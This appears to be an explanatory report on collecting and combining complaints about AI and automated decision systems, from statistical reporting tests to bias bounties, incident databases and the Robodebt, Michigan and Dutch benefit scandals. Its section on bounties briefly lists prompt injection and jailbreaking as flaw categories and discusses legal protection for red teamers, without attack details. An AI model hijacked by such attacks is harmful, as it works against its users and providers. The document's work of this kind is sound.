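The flagged groups did suffer more harm than average, even though many of the simulated reports came from people with poor finances. But raising β, the limit on over-representation, from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to flag a group nearly twentyfold. A group whose over-representation is 1.9 is well above a limit of 1.2 but only just above 1.8, so the difference is harder to detect. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid with their tests.

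The other tests did worse in different ways. The strict counting test needed 1,546 reports at a β of 1.2 when everyone reported, and at 1.8 it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in 24 of the 100 runs. The approximate test needed only 69 reports at 1.2, but it could pick the wrong group. In a third version of the simulation, where applicants with worse finances reported more, the groups the approximate test flagged at a β of 1.6 had an average relative risk of 1.05.

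The simulation also shows why the assumption about b is hard to justify. Even when every refused applicant reported, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. The lenders had refused many members of that group with unhealthy finances, and those people reported too, which raised the ratio even though the group was no more inclined to complain than anyone else. At a b of 2.3, a β of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.8, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test did much better than its guarantee in this trial, but an administrator without the lenders' data could not have known that.

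Another problem is that the measure of harm counts wrongful refusals as a share of all applicants instead of suitable ones. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants with healthy finances, whatever their group. If 80% of one group and 50% of all applicants have healthy finances, the lender wrongly refuses 8% of the group and 5% of applicants overall. The group's relative risk is 1.6, even though the lender treats equally suitable people alike. Comparing reports with each group's share of suitable applicants would solve this, if the administrator could find out who was suitable.

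Finally, real applicants would report far less often. If one refused applicant in 100 sent a report, 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals, and 9,977 would take about a million.

### Why the test finds small groups last

When two groups are equally over-represented, the test usually flags the larger one first. A small group supplies few of the reports, so its pot rarely grows and the administrator waits longer for enough reports to rule out chance. The following figures assume an over-representation of 2.4, a β of 1.5, 115 groups and the best possible stake.

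| Group's share of the population | Group's share of reports | Total reports needed | Reports from the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | About 250 | About 61 |
| 1% | 2.4% | About 3,000 | About 73 |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | About 31,000 | About 74 |

The number of reports needed from a group's own members hardly changes with the group's size, but a small group takes much longer to supply them. If 1% of the people a system serves send a report, the system would have to serve about 3.1 million people to produce 31,000 reports, and only about 3,100 of the people served would belong to the smallest group in the table. A single hospital or employer will almost never receive enough reports from the smallest subgroups. The administrator would have to combine reports from many deployers of the same system, or investigate after a handful of similar complaints without waiting for statistical proof.

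### How unevenly people report

Everything so far depends on how much reporting varies between groups, and the best measurements come from outside AI. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. A district with few reports may have few fallen trees or residents who rarely report them. To tell these apart, the researchers used duplicates. The first report proves that a tree has fallen, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in the area report:

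reporting rate = number of further reports ÷ total time from each first report to the city's inspection

If there are 60 further reports about the trees in one district over a combined 300 days, the rate is 0.2 a day, so the first report of a fallen tree comes about five days after it falls, on average. With 20 further reports over the same time, the average delay is about 15 days.

Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems three times as quickly as residents of Queens, even when the problems were similar. Reporting was faster in New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents. If two equally large groups suffered the same harm but one sent three times as many reports, over-representation would be 1.5 for that group and 0.5 for the other. People may not report AI errors as they report fallen trees, but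 if they do, the method will be least sensitive to errors that affect poorer and non-white people.

Duplicate reports are unlikely to help with most decisions about individuals, because only one applicant experiences a particular loan refusal, whereas many people can report the same tree. The technique could work for a fault that many users encounter at once, such as a bad update to a chatbot.

Complete records can also show how many cases go unreported. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, a study in the Valencia region of Spain, compared cases of a rare nerve disorder found in health records with reports to the regional drug safety centre. Although the illness is serious, only 27.5% of the cases after vaccination had led to a report. In earlier research cited by the study, the proportion ranged from 12% to 64%, depending on the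 vaccine. A lender or hospital could similarly review a random sample of an AI system's decisions and count how many of the wrong ones had led to a report.

### What doctors report about AI scribes

Reporting on AI products can be sparser still. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the feedback that doctors in a large US hospital system sent about a scribe from the company Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 consultations and could write comments inside the app. They commented on 467 consultations (0.93%), and all of the comments came from 55 of the doctors.

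One doctor supplied 151 of the 467 comments, almost a third. The researchers removed comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by subject. The largest category, with 72 comments, concerned errors in medication names, doses and instructions. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to reflect the persistence of a single sleep specialist. This category remained even when the researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor, but the scribe may still be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

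This is also a problem for the statistical tests, because they treat each report as independent evidence. An administrator can count each person once, but that leaves fewer reports.

The comments hint that errors may affect some groups of patients more than others. A language model's summary of the comments lists mistranslations and omissions in consultations with an interpreter, and some doctors complained that the scribe misgendered patients. The comments don't show how often either problem occurred. Only doctors could report these errors in this system, although patients bear the consequences.

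Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found errors in a much larger share of notes. In their audit, *One note in three*, they gave 142 consultations to three unnamed commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each of the rest, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes invented names for patients whose names were inaudible, and two scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Doctors checked samples of the surviving errors without knowing the models' verdicts, and confirmed 20 of 21 in one sample and all 12 in another.

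Dividing 0.93% by 31.3% does not give the share of faulty notes that doctors report. The hospital figure counts comments, including some that praised the scribe or asked for a different layout. The audit used recordings and written scenarios, many of them with actors. Its scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied a missing name. Leaving out invented identities and dates reduces the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. The hospital and the audit may also have used different products or versions.

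The audit's result also depends heavily on how it defines an error. In a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues found errors in 27.8% under their strict standard. When they prompted one of the models to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%. Doctors who comment on a note apply their own standards, which nobody has measured.

The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that a lack of error reports is poor evidence of accuracy. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. A busy doctor has little reason to report the error as well.

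### Changes in the number of reports

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a count of incidents mixes how much people use a system, how often it harms them and how readily they report the harm:

number of reports = uses × harm per use × reports per harm

If reports double while use also doubles, the system has probably not become more dangerous. If people report the same share of harm each year, the trend in reports relative to use can show whether harm is becoming more common, even if most harm goes unreported. Publicity raises that share, because people who read about an error are more likely to notice and report it themselves.

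The share of complaints among all feedback does not measure the error rate. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Canvas Medical, describe 107 comments about the company's scribe. Error reports fell from 79% to 30% of the comments over about three months, which they attribute to repairs. The repairs may well have worked, but the share would also fall if satisfied doctors started commenting more often.

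### Aggregated individual reporting

Jessica Dai, who led the reporting test, has since argued for permanent reporting systems for AI. She and her colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which affected people can report their experiences with a specific AI system at any time. The administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and a pattern that meets a set condition leads to action. In June 2026 they knew of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases built from news coverage rarely hold enough comparable reports about any one system.

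Combining reports matters because answering them one by one can leave the underlying fault in place. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the companies, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from them. By contrast, the managers of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine and investigate when they find them.

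Some projects have already combined reports about algorithms with useful results. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. A disproportionate share of these videos had been recommended by YouTube, and people who did not speak English were the worst affected. One person's viewing history would have given no reason to suspect this difference. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A later project, FairFare, collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers and influenced legislation.

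Who runs the reporting system affects what happens after an alarm. A provider can repair its AI system and knows when that system last changed, but it can also withhold the results. A hospital or other deployer cannot alter the product, though it can warn its staff and press the provider for a repair. An outside organisation is more independent but usually knows little beyond what the reports contain. It also needs money, often from foundations, and several such projects have closed or changed hands. Its most realistic uses for an alarm are to demand the provider's records or prepare a legal case, though courts will expect a different measure of disparity.

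The groups don't have to be demographic. An administrator of a vaccine database could test whether one batch produces too many reports. Someone monitoring an AI system could use the same method to compare software versions or hospitals, which might reveal that a recent update had introduced an error.

### Unknown population shares

The method fails if the administrator has the wrong population shares. If the group with 24% of the reports actually makes up 15% of applicants, not the assumed 10%, its over-representation falls from 2.4 to 1.6, and the guaranteed relative risk at a b of 1.5 falls from 1.6 to 1.07. US mortgage lenders must disclose data on their applicants, but a chatbot's provider may not know its users' race or age. An outside organisation studying a hiring tool would have to ask employers for data on their applicants.

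Dai and colleagues treat estimating each group's share of users as a routine problem. That is reasonable when a survey can reach all the groups, but a survey in one language will underestimate the share of users who speak another. A cautious administrator can use the highest plausible share for each group, but will then need more reports to establish a pattern.

### False reports

Anyone can submit a report, including people with a grudge or a commercial interest. Online reviewers sometimes organise to flood a product with bad ratings, and coordinated reports can easily fool the betting test in the same way. With 115 groups and a stake of 0.7, 16 consecutive reports from supposed members of the example group would turn £1 into more than £1,150 and set off an alarm.

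A company could also use false reports to hide a real problem. If 24 of 100 genuine reports come from one group, 60 invented reports from other groups reduce that group's share to 15%, and the test finds nothing unusual. This may be the more serious risk, because a normal result gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Asking for proof, such as the reference number of a loan application, would prevent most abuse of both kinds. It would also discourage some people with genuine complaints, especially if they fear the lender will learn who they are. Checking a random sample of reports demands less of the people who submit them, but an outside organisation would need the lender's cooperation to do it.

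### Privacy of group data

The test works only if people disclose characteristics such as race and age, which many would hesitate to give to the company that refused them. Removing names is not enough to protect people who complain. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a bank with 1,000 applicants has about one from that group, and anyone with access to the bank's files could work out who had complained.

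An outside administrator could hold the data so that the company has no access to it. It could also delete each person's details after updating the totals, because the betting test needs only a few running totals for each group. But without the original reports, the administrator could no longer check for duplicates, contact people for more information or test a group it had not thought of at the start.

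## Company reporting channels, bounties and public incident databases

AI has no mainstream public system for combining individual reports, so people who notice an error must rely on channels that mostly serve other purposes. Suppose a bank's automated phone line keeps mishearing a customer because of her accent. She could complain to the bank, write to the company that made the speech recogniser, enter a contest for finding bias if one is running, or report the problem to a public database. Someone may read her report, but in most cases no law requires them to reply, investigate or fix anything.

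### Feedback buttons and forms

Chatbot users can usually press a thumbs-down button below an answer, which sends the company the exchange and any comment they add. Many companies also provide an email address, a web form or a forum. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found such channels across the companies that make large models. But the companies rarely published summaries of the feedback, and disclosed little about how they respond to reports or offer redress. Users who report an error therefore can't tell whether anyone will read the report, or whether many others have reported the same error.

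According to Pratt and Tanjaya, companies stay silent partly because openness about a model's effects conflicts with their wish to protect trade secrets and avoid legal scrutiny.

These channels also serve users, who are often not the people the error harms. The bank's customer has no button for reporting an error, and neither did the patients whose notes Abridge's scribe drafted. If the customer complains to the bank, an employee may record the complaint as a problem with the phone line and never tell the speech recogniser's provider.

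### Inboxes for security flaws

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws. Someone who finds a way into a company's customer records reports it privately and publishes the details only after the company has fixed it. Companies state these rules and the kinds of flaws they accept in a vulnerability disclosure policy. Some also pay for valid reports, which is called a bug bounty.

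Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for public reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no public channel. Among companies that make large models, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms, which customers can use to build their own predictive models.

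Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and they disagreed about which ones to accept.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 1 | 6 |

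This count has no separate row for bias, although some companies introduced bounty prices for specific problems such as bias in 2024. The companies' reasons for excluding reports would rule out many differential errors. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, generally on security, and five rejected flaws that others could not reliably reproduce. A single demonstration proves a security flaw, but showing that a speech recogniser does worse with an accent takes more than one misheard sentence. The bank's customer would need recordings of many speakers, and her report could still be excluded because the flaw gives nobody access to an account.

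How a company handles a report depends on what it has promised. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies promised an answer within 90 days, while others promised one only "as soon as possible".

### Legal protection for outside testers

Users may have to break a provider's rules to test a suspected flaw properly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024; red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses) reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit tests for most sensitive flaws. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore choose less sensitive subjects or tell only close contacts what they have found. This account comes partly from informal discussions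 among researchers, so it doesn't show how much research the rules have prevented.

Longpre and his co-authors asked companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of people who test their systems in good faith, or take legal action against them. Testers would have to follow the company's disclosure policy. To prevent criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or non-profits vouch for testers, or it could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process.

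Piao and colleagues found that about one in five of the 264 companies already offered legal protection. The clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also advised against charging people for good-faith security research. But its definition of that research covers the search for security flaws, so someone who tests whether software mishears an accent may not qualify.

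In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers wrote about how outsiders should report the flaws they find. According to Dai and colleagues, that paper reviews law and policy, classifies existing disclosure methods and sets out a sample procedure. Dai and colleagues consider such procedures a useful start, although the procedures do not require anyone to combine the reports.

### Twitter's bounty for bias

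In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping software, which users had complained about the year before. The contest, which Twitter (2021) called the first of its kind in the industry, ran from 30 July to 6 August and was open to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bounty platform. Twitter shared the model and its code, so entrants could test any number of pictures without posting them. Four judges scored the entries on the type of harm, the code and the entrant's explanation of why the problem mattered.

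| Prize | What the entry showed |
|---|---|
| First | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | In pictures of several people, it rarely chose someone with white hair |
| Third | In memes, it favoured English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Padding around a picture could prevent the crop |

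Twitter's own tests had concentrated on race and gender. Within a week, outsiders had also found biases involving age and language. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* also mentions entries about veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that a member of Twitter's ethics team said finding all these biases would have taken the company a year.

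The winner of Twitter's bounty contest built a tool that altered faces until the cropping model was more likely to keep them in the picture, then examined how they had changed. This method shows which changes make a face more likely to be kept, but not how often the effect occurs in ordinary photographs. To measure that, Twitter would have needed another large test like the one it had run on random pairs of celebrities.

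Twitter was already abandoning automatic cropping, so the contest did not lead it to fix the model. The company said it would use the scoring system in its internal risk assessments. It also hoped the findings would help others who had trained models on the same public data about where people look in pictures.

Kayser-Bril thought the prizes were small. Five winners shared $7,000, an average of $1,400, and about 25 other entrants received nothing, while the average payment for a security flaw was over $10,000. He attributed the gap to incentives. Companies must disclose data breaches and may lose customers over them, but the people affected by bias are often not paying customers, and regulators had little capacity to detect it. He also thought Twitter had chosen a relatively unimportant algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures, instead of one that ranks posts or matches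 people with advertisements.

Twitter ran the contest only once, and warned that it would mark any bias report sent to its permanent security bounty "Not Applicable" and close it. Five years later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that many AI bounties still excluded bias and that some were open only to invited researchers.

### FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form

FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, is an online form for sending one report about an AI system to many organisations. To design it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing channels and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

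They identified three faults in the existing reporting arrangements. Even experienced AI researchers struggle to find the right channel, partly because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Each organisation also asks for different information, so someone who finds the same flaw in several companies' models must write a separate report for each. Finally, recipients do not normally pass reports on, so the person who found the flaw has to alert everyone else affected.

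| Channel | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, security bounty | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google, AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic, security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
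| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, and MITRE, an American non-profit, coordinate work on security problems in many companies' products. Their long forms help specialists investigate flaws but discourage people from reporting them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a person used, how they accessed it and where they were, but the bank's customer could supply only her location.

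FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. Otherwise, it shows only the questions relevant to the case and suggests recipients. The person can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the site sends the report to all of those chosen in a standard format that their software can read. People can also download the report and send it themselves.

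FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including bias, but recipients don't have to act on them. The site also keeps no central store of reports, which protects its users but prevents it from counting how many reports describe the same error. Each recipient would have to look for patterns in the reports it received. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements such as "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

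### The AI Incident Database

A public database can make a complaint visible even when the company ignores it. Anyone can submit material to the AI Incident Database, which Rao and colleagues compared with the risks in model cards. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a "report" as a source, such as a news article or court filing, and an "incident" as the event it describes. Ten articles about one wrongful arrest are therefore ten reports of one incident. Under the guide, editors record each incident's date, the system involved, its alleged developer and deployer, and who was harmed. They do not decide whether the allegations are true.

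To count as an incident, a submission must pass five tests:

1. It describes a specific event.
2. It identifies an AI system, though not necessarily the exact model.
3. The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without that system.
4. Someone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

The bank customer's report would probably fail the fourth test, because editors leave out ordinary inconvenience. If she had missed a mortgage payment because of the phone line's mistakes, the editors might accept it. She would still need a source they could cite, although a first-hand post on social media can be enough when no other direct evidence exists.

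An incident must involve a specific event, so evidence that a system makes more errors for one group than another may not qualify. If researchers show that a speech recogniser mishears one group twice as often as another but describe no individual cases, editors file the study as an "issue", a category for hazards and general concerns. One person's dramatic experience can be filed as an incident, even though it is much weaker evidence of a pattern.

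Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), though this is not an exact count because editors sometimes merge duplicates. Of the 148 numbers added in the latest three months, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence, but only eight under public-sector power and civil rights and five under economic and employment harms.

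Atherton warns against treating such figures as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch contains many cases from Kosovo because reports about manipulated election videos prompted him to search the local press for earlier cases. Entries can also appear long after the event. For example, the batch includes the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland, which the database dates to June 2021. Police allegedly relied on a face recognition lead in that case.

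*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that central banks, companies and researchers were among those who rely on it. But a company named in an entry has no duty to the database to respond, and the project was still looking for stable funding.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, finds AI incidents in news reports, so it doesn't depend on people submitting them. Its monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI software then summarises each event and labels it an incident if it has caused harm or a hazard if it plausibly could.

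In mid-September 2026 the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards, over ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The totals are not comparable, because AIM also includes events in which nobody was harmed. Its entries for that month include a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies and a study of excessive reliance on chatbots. Automation allows the OECD to cover far more news than human editors could, but AIM cannot list errors that no journalist has written about.

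### Why news events cannot give an error rate

To calculate how often a system fails, someone needs two numbers:

error rate = wrong outputs ÷ all outputs

A catalogue of news events supplies neither. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported, and its entries are events rather than individual errors. In the AI Incident Database, one entry covers Discord's reported banning of more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and another covers a single man, Robert Dillon, whom Florida police reportedly arrested after a false face match.

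The total number of outputs is usually missing too. Suppose a catalogue contains two wrongful arrests linked to the same face recognition program. That is one known wrongful arrest per 50,000 searches if police made 100,000 searches with the program, but one per 5 million if they made 10 million. To compare groups, a researcher would also need to know how many searches concerned members of each group and how many of those went wrong.

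Better editing cannot supply this information. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Dai and colleagues write that such collections cover many different systems, so counting the entries shows only roughly how often news events of each type and severity occur.

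Incident databases can still be informative. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes to track which problems are gaining or losing coverage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and severity. The project's results show trends in reported failures.

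For someone choosing or testing a system, a single well-documented entry may be more useful than any count of incidents. It shows that a failure is possible, identifies the companies involved and preserves the sources. A police force considering face recognition can read about the arrests of Williams and Dillon, then ask the provider for false match rates by demographic group at the threshold the force plans to use.

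## How complaints lead to investigations by journalists, ombudsmen and researchers

Many entries in incident databases exist because a journalist or a public body looked into complaints that an agency had already rejected. Between 2013 and 2019, authorities in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money from large numbers of benefit claimants, often on false grounds. Officials in all three places handled objections one at a time for years before admitting that their methods were at fault. Only the Dutch authorities used machine learning, while the other two programs followed fixed rules. But outsiders can learn from official inquiries and court records what the agencies knew and when, which is rarely possible with a commercial AI product.

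### Robodebt: debts calculated from average income

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported:

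suspected undeclared income = annual income ÷ 26 − income reported for that fortnight

If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the software would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. They would then seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight they were unemployed. The department then asked for evidence to the contrary, for periods as far back as 2010, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not supply it. The calculation is accurate only for people with steady wages, and many people who move on and off benefits have earnings that vary.

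Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal sent to the Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled the department's staff while they prepared the proposal.

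Complaints rose once the program expanded. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports evidence that social security complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates grievances against government bodies, almost doubled in late 2016. The Ombudsman's investigation should have turned these separate complaints into a public finding, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman criticised parts of the program and concluded that it was operating consistently with the law. The government then cited this conclusion in its defence.

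The Ombudsman had relied on officials who were not telling the truth. A later Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) found that Serena Wilson of the policy department did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. Officials later handed over the advice but falsely said the plan had since changed, and they withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown this was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

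The program was still running in September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the income averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from average income alone, and in 2020 it cancelled the debts it had raised that way. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020.

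*Accountability and justice*, a submission that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the program raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Australian Prime Minister's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Irregular earners are not a protected group in discrimination law, and the official findings concern the program's legality and accuracy, not unequal treatment by race, sex or age.

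### Michigan: an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar error with wages. Its MiDAS system, which went into full operation in October 2013, searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud and then collected the money. A judge on the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. It followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules.

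When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The rules treated anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as having committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Many claimants missed the questionnaire because it went to an old address, or to an online account they no longer checked after finding work. A consultancy had recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions and that the form warn people about the consequences of not replying, but the agency did neither.

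Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a claimant it calls Sue. She started a job on 14 February 2014, but the software spread her wages for the quarter evenly over all 13 weeks, so she seemed to have been working since the start of January. If she had earned $6,500 by the end of March, for instance, it would have assigned $500 to each week, including those before the job began. The agency demanded more than $11,000. A judge dismissed the accusation after her lawyer explained the arithmetic.

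Lawyers were well placed to notice the pattern because they saw many claimants' cases. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed people, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud accusations had risen sharply around the time the agency introduced the system. By mid-2015, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit had listed about 250 people who had faced questionable accusations. They were a tiny share of the total, but their cases could support a federal lawsuit that the centre had joined in April. In August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself.

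The agency still did not accept that the earlier decisions were wrong. In February 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). In other appeals, judges sided with the agency 21% of the time. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, learned of the problem from the audit and pressed the governor to review every case.

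An agency spokesman, Ken Silfven, replied that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. He also said state law prevented the agency from reopening cases more than a year old. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that federal labour officials disagreed, because Michigan had broken federal law when it made the accusations, and that the state risked losing $100 million in funding.

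The state then reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. This result became public in December 2016. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings that nobody had appealed | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
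|---|---|---|
| Decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators prevented some errors but still got almost half of their cases wrong. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals in an earlier batch of cases with staff involvement to averaging wages over a quarter. A human reviewer who accepts a false average will reach the same wrong conclusion as the automated system.

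The agency said that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people who did not intend to commit fraud, so a reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. But an overpayment without fraud does not justify a fourfold penalty. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were falsely accused of fraud. Neither the audit nor the agency's review reported results by race or sex, so they cannot show whether the false accusations fell more heavily on a protected group.

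### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved machine learning and discrimination, but software caused only part of the damage. The Dutch tax authority pays an allowance to parents who use childcare. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) explains that the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the data protection authority ruled that using citizenship in this way was discriminatory and had gone on from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

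A separate anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, looked for dishonest childcare agencies. If the team suspected one, the tax authority could stop the allowance of every parent who used it before examining any individual family. Leading officials discussed this as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, although they had no data to support the ratio. In the CAF 11 case, the tax authority stopped payments even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

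The tax authority also took an "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs could have to repay all of it. Missing signatures could have the same result. The largest demands generally went to the poorest parents, because the allowance was higher for people on low incomes. No law explicitly required this approach. The government's lawyer had suggested a more proportionate one in 2009, but the tax authority chose the strict one, and the highest administrative court allowed it until October 2019.

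Parents and people acting for them began writing to the social affairs minister in December 2013. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families in the CAF 11 case, finding that the authority had treated them unfairly and taken far too long to handle their objections. A month later the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. An official had already argued for compensation in an internal memo that March, but nobody told Wiebes.

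His successor, Menno Snel, treated CAF 11 as an isolated case. A lawyer for the parents, Eva González Pérez, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and several members of parliament kept pressing for documents and answers. In 2019 Snel learned that the same methods had harmed parents in other cases. That November, an official advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the treatment of the CAF 11 parents. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of people were accused of fraud. That figure covers the whole affair, not only the parents the model selected.

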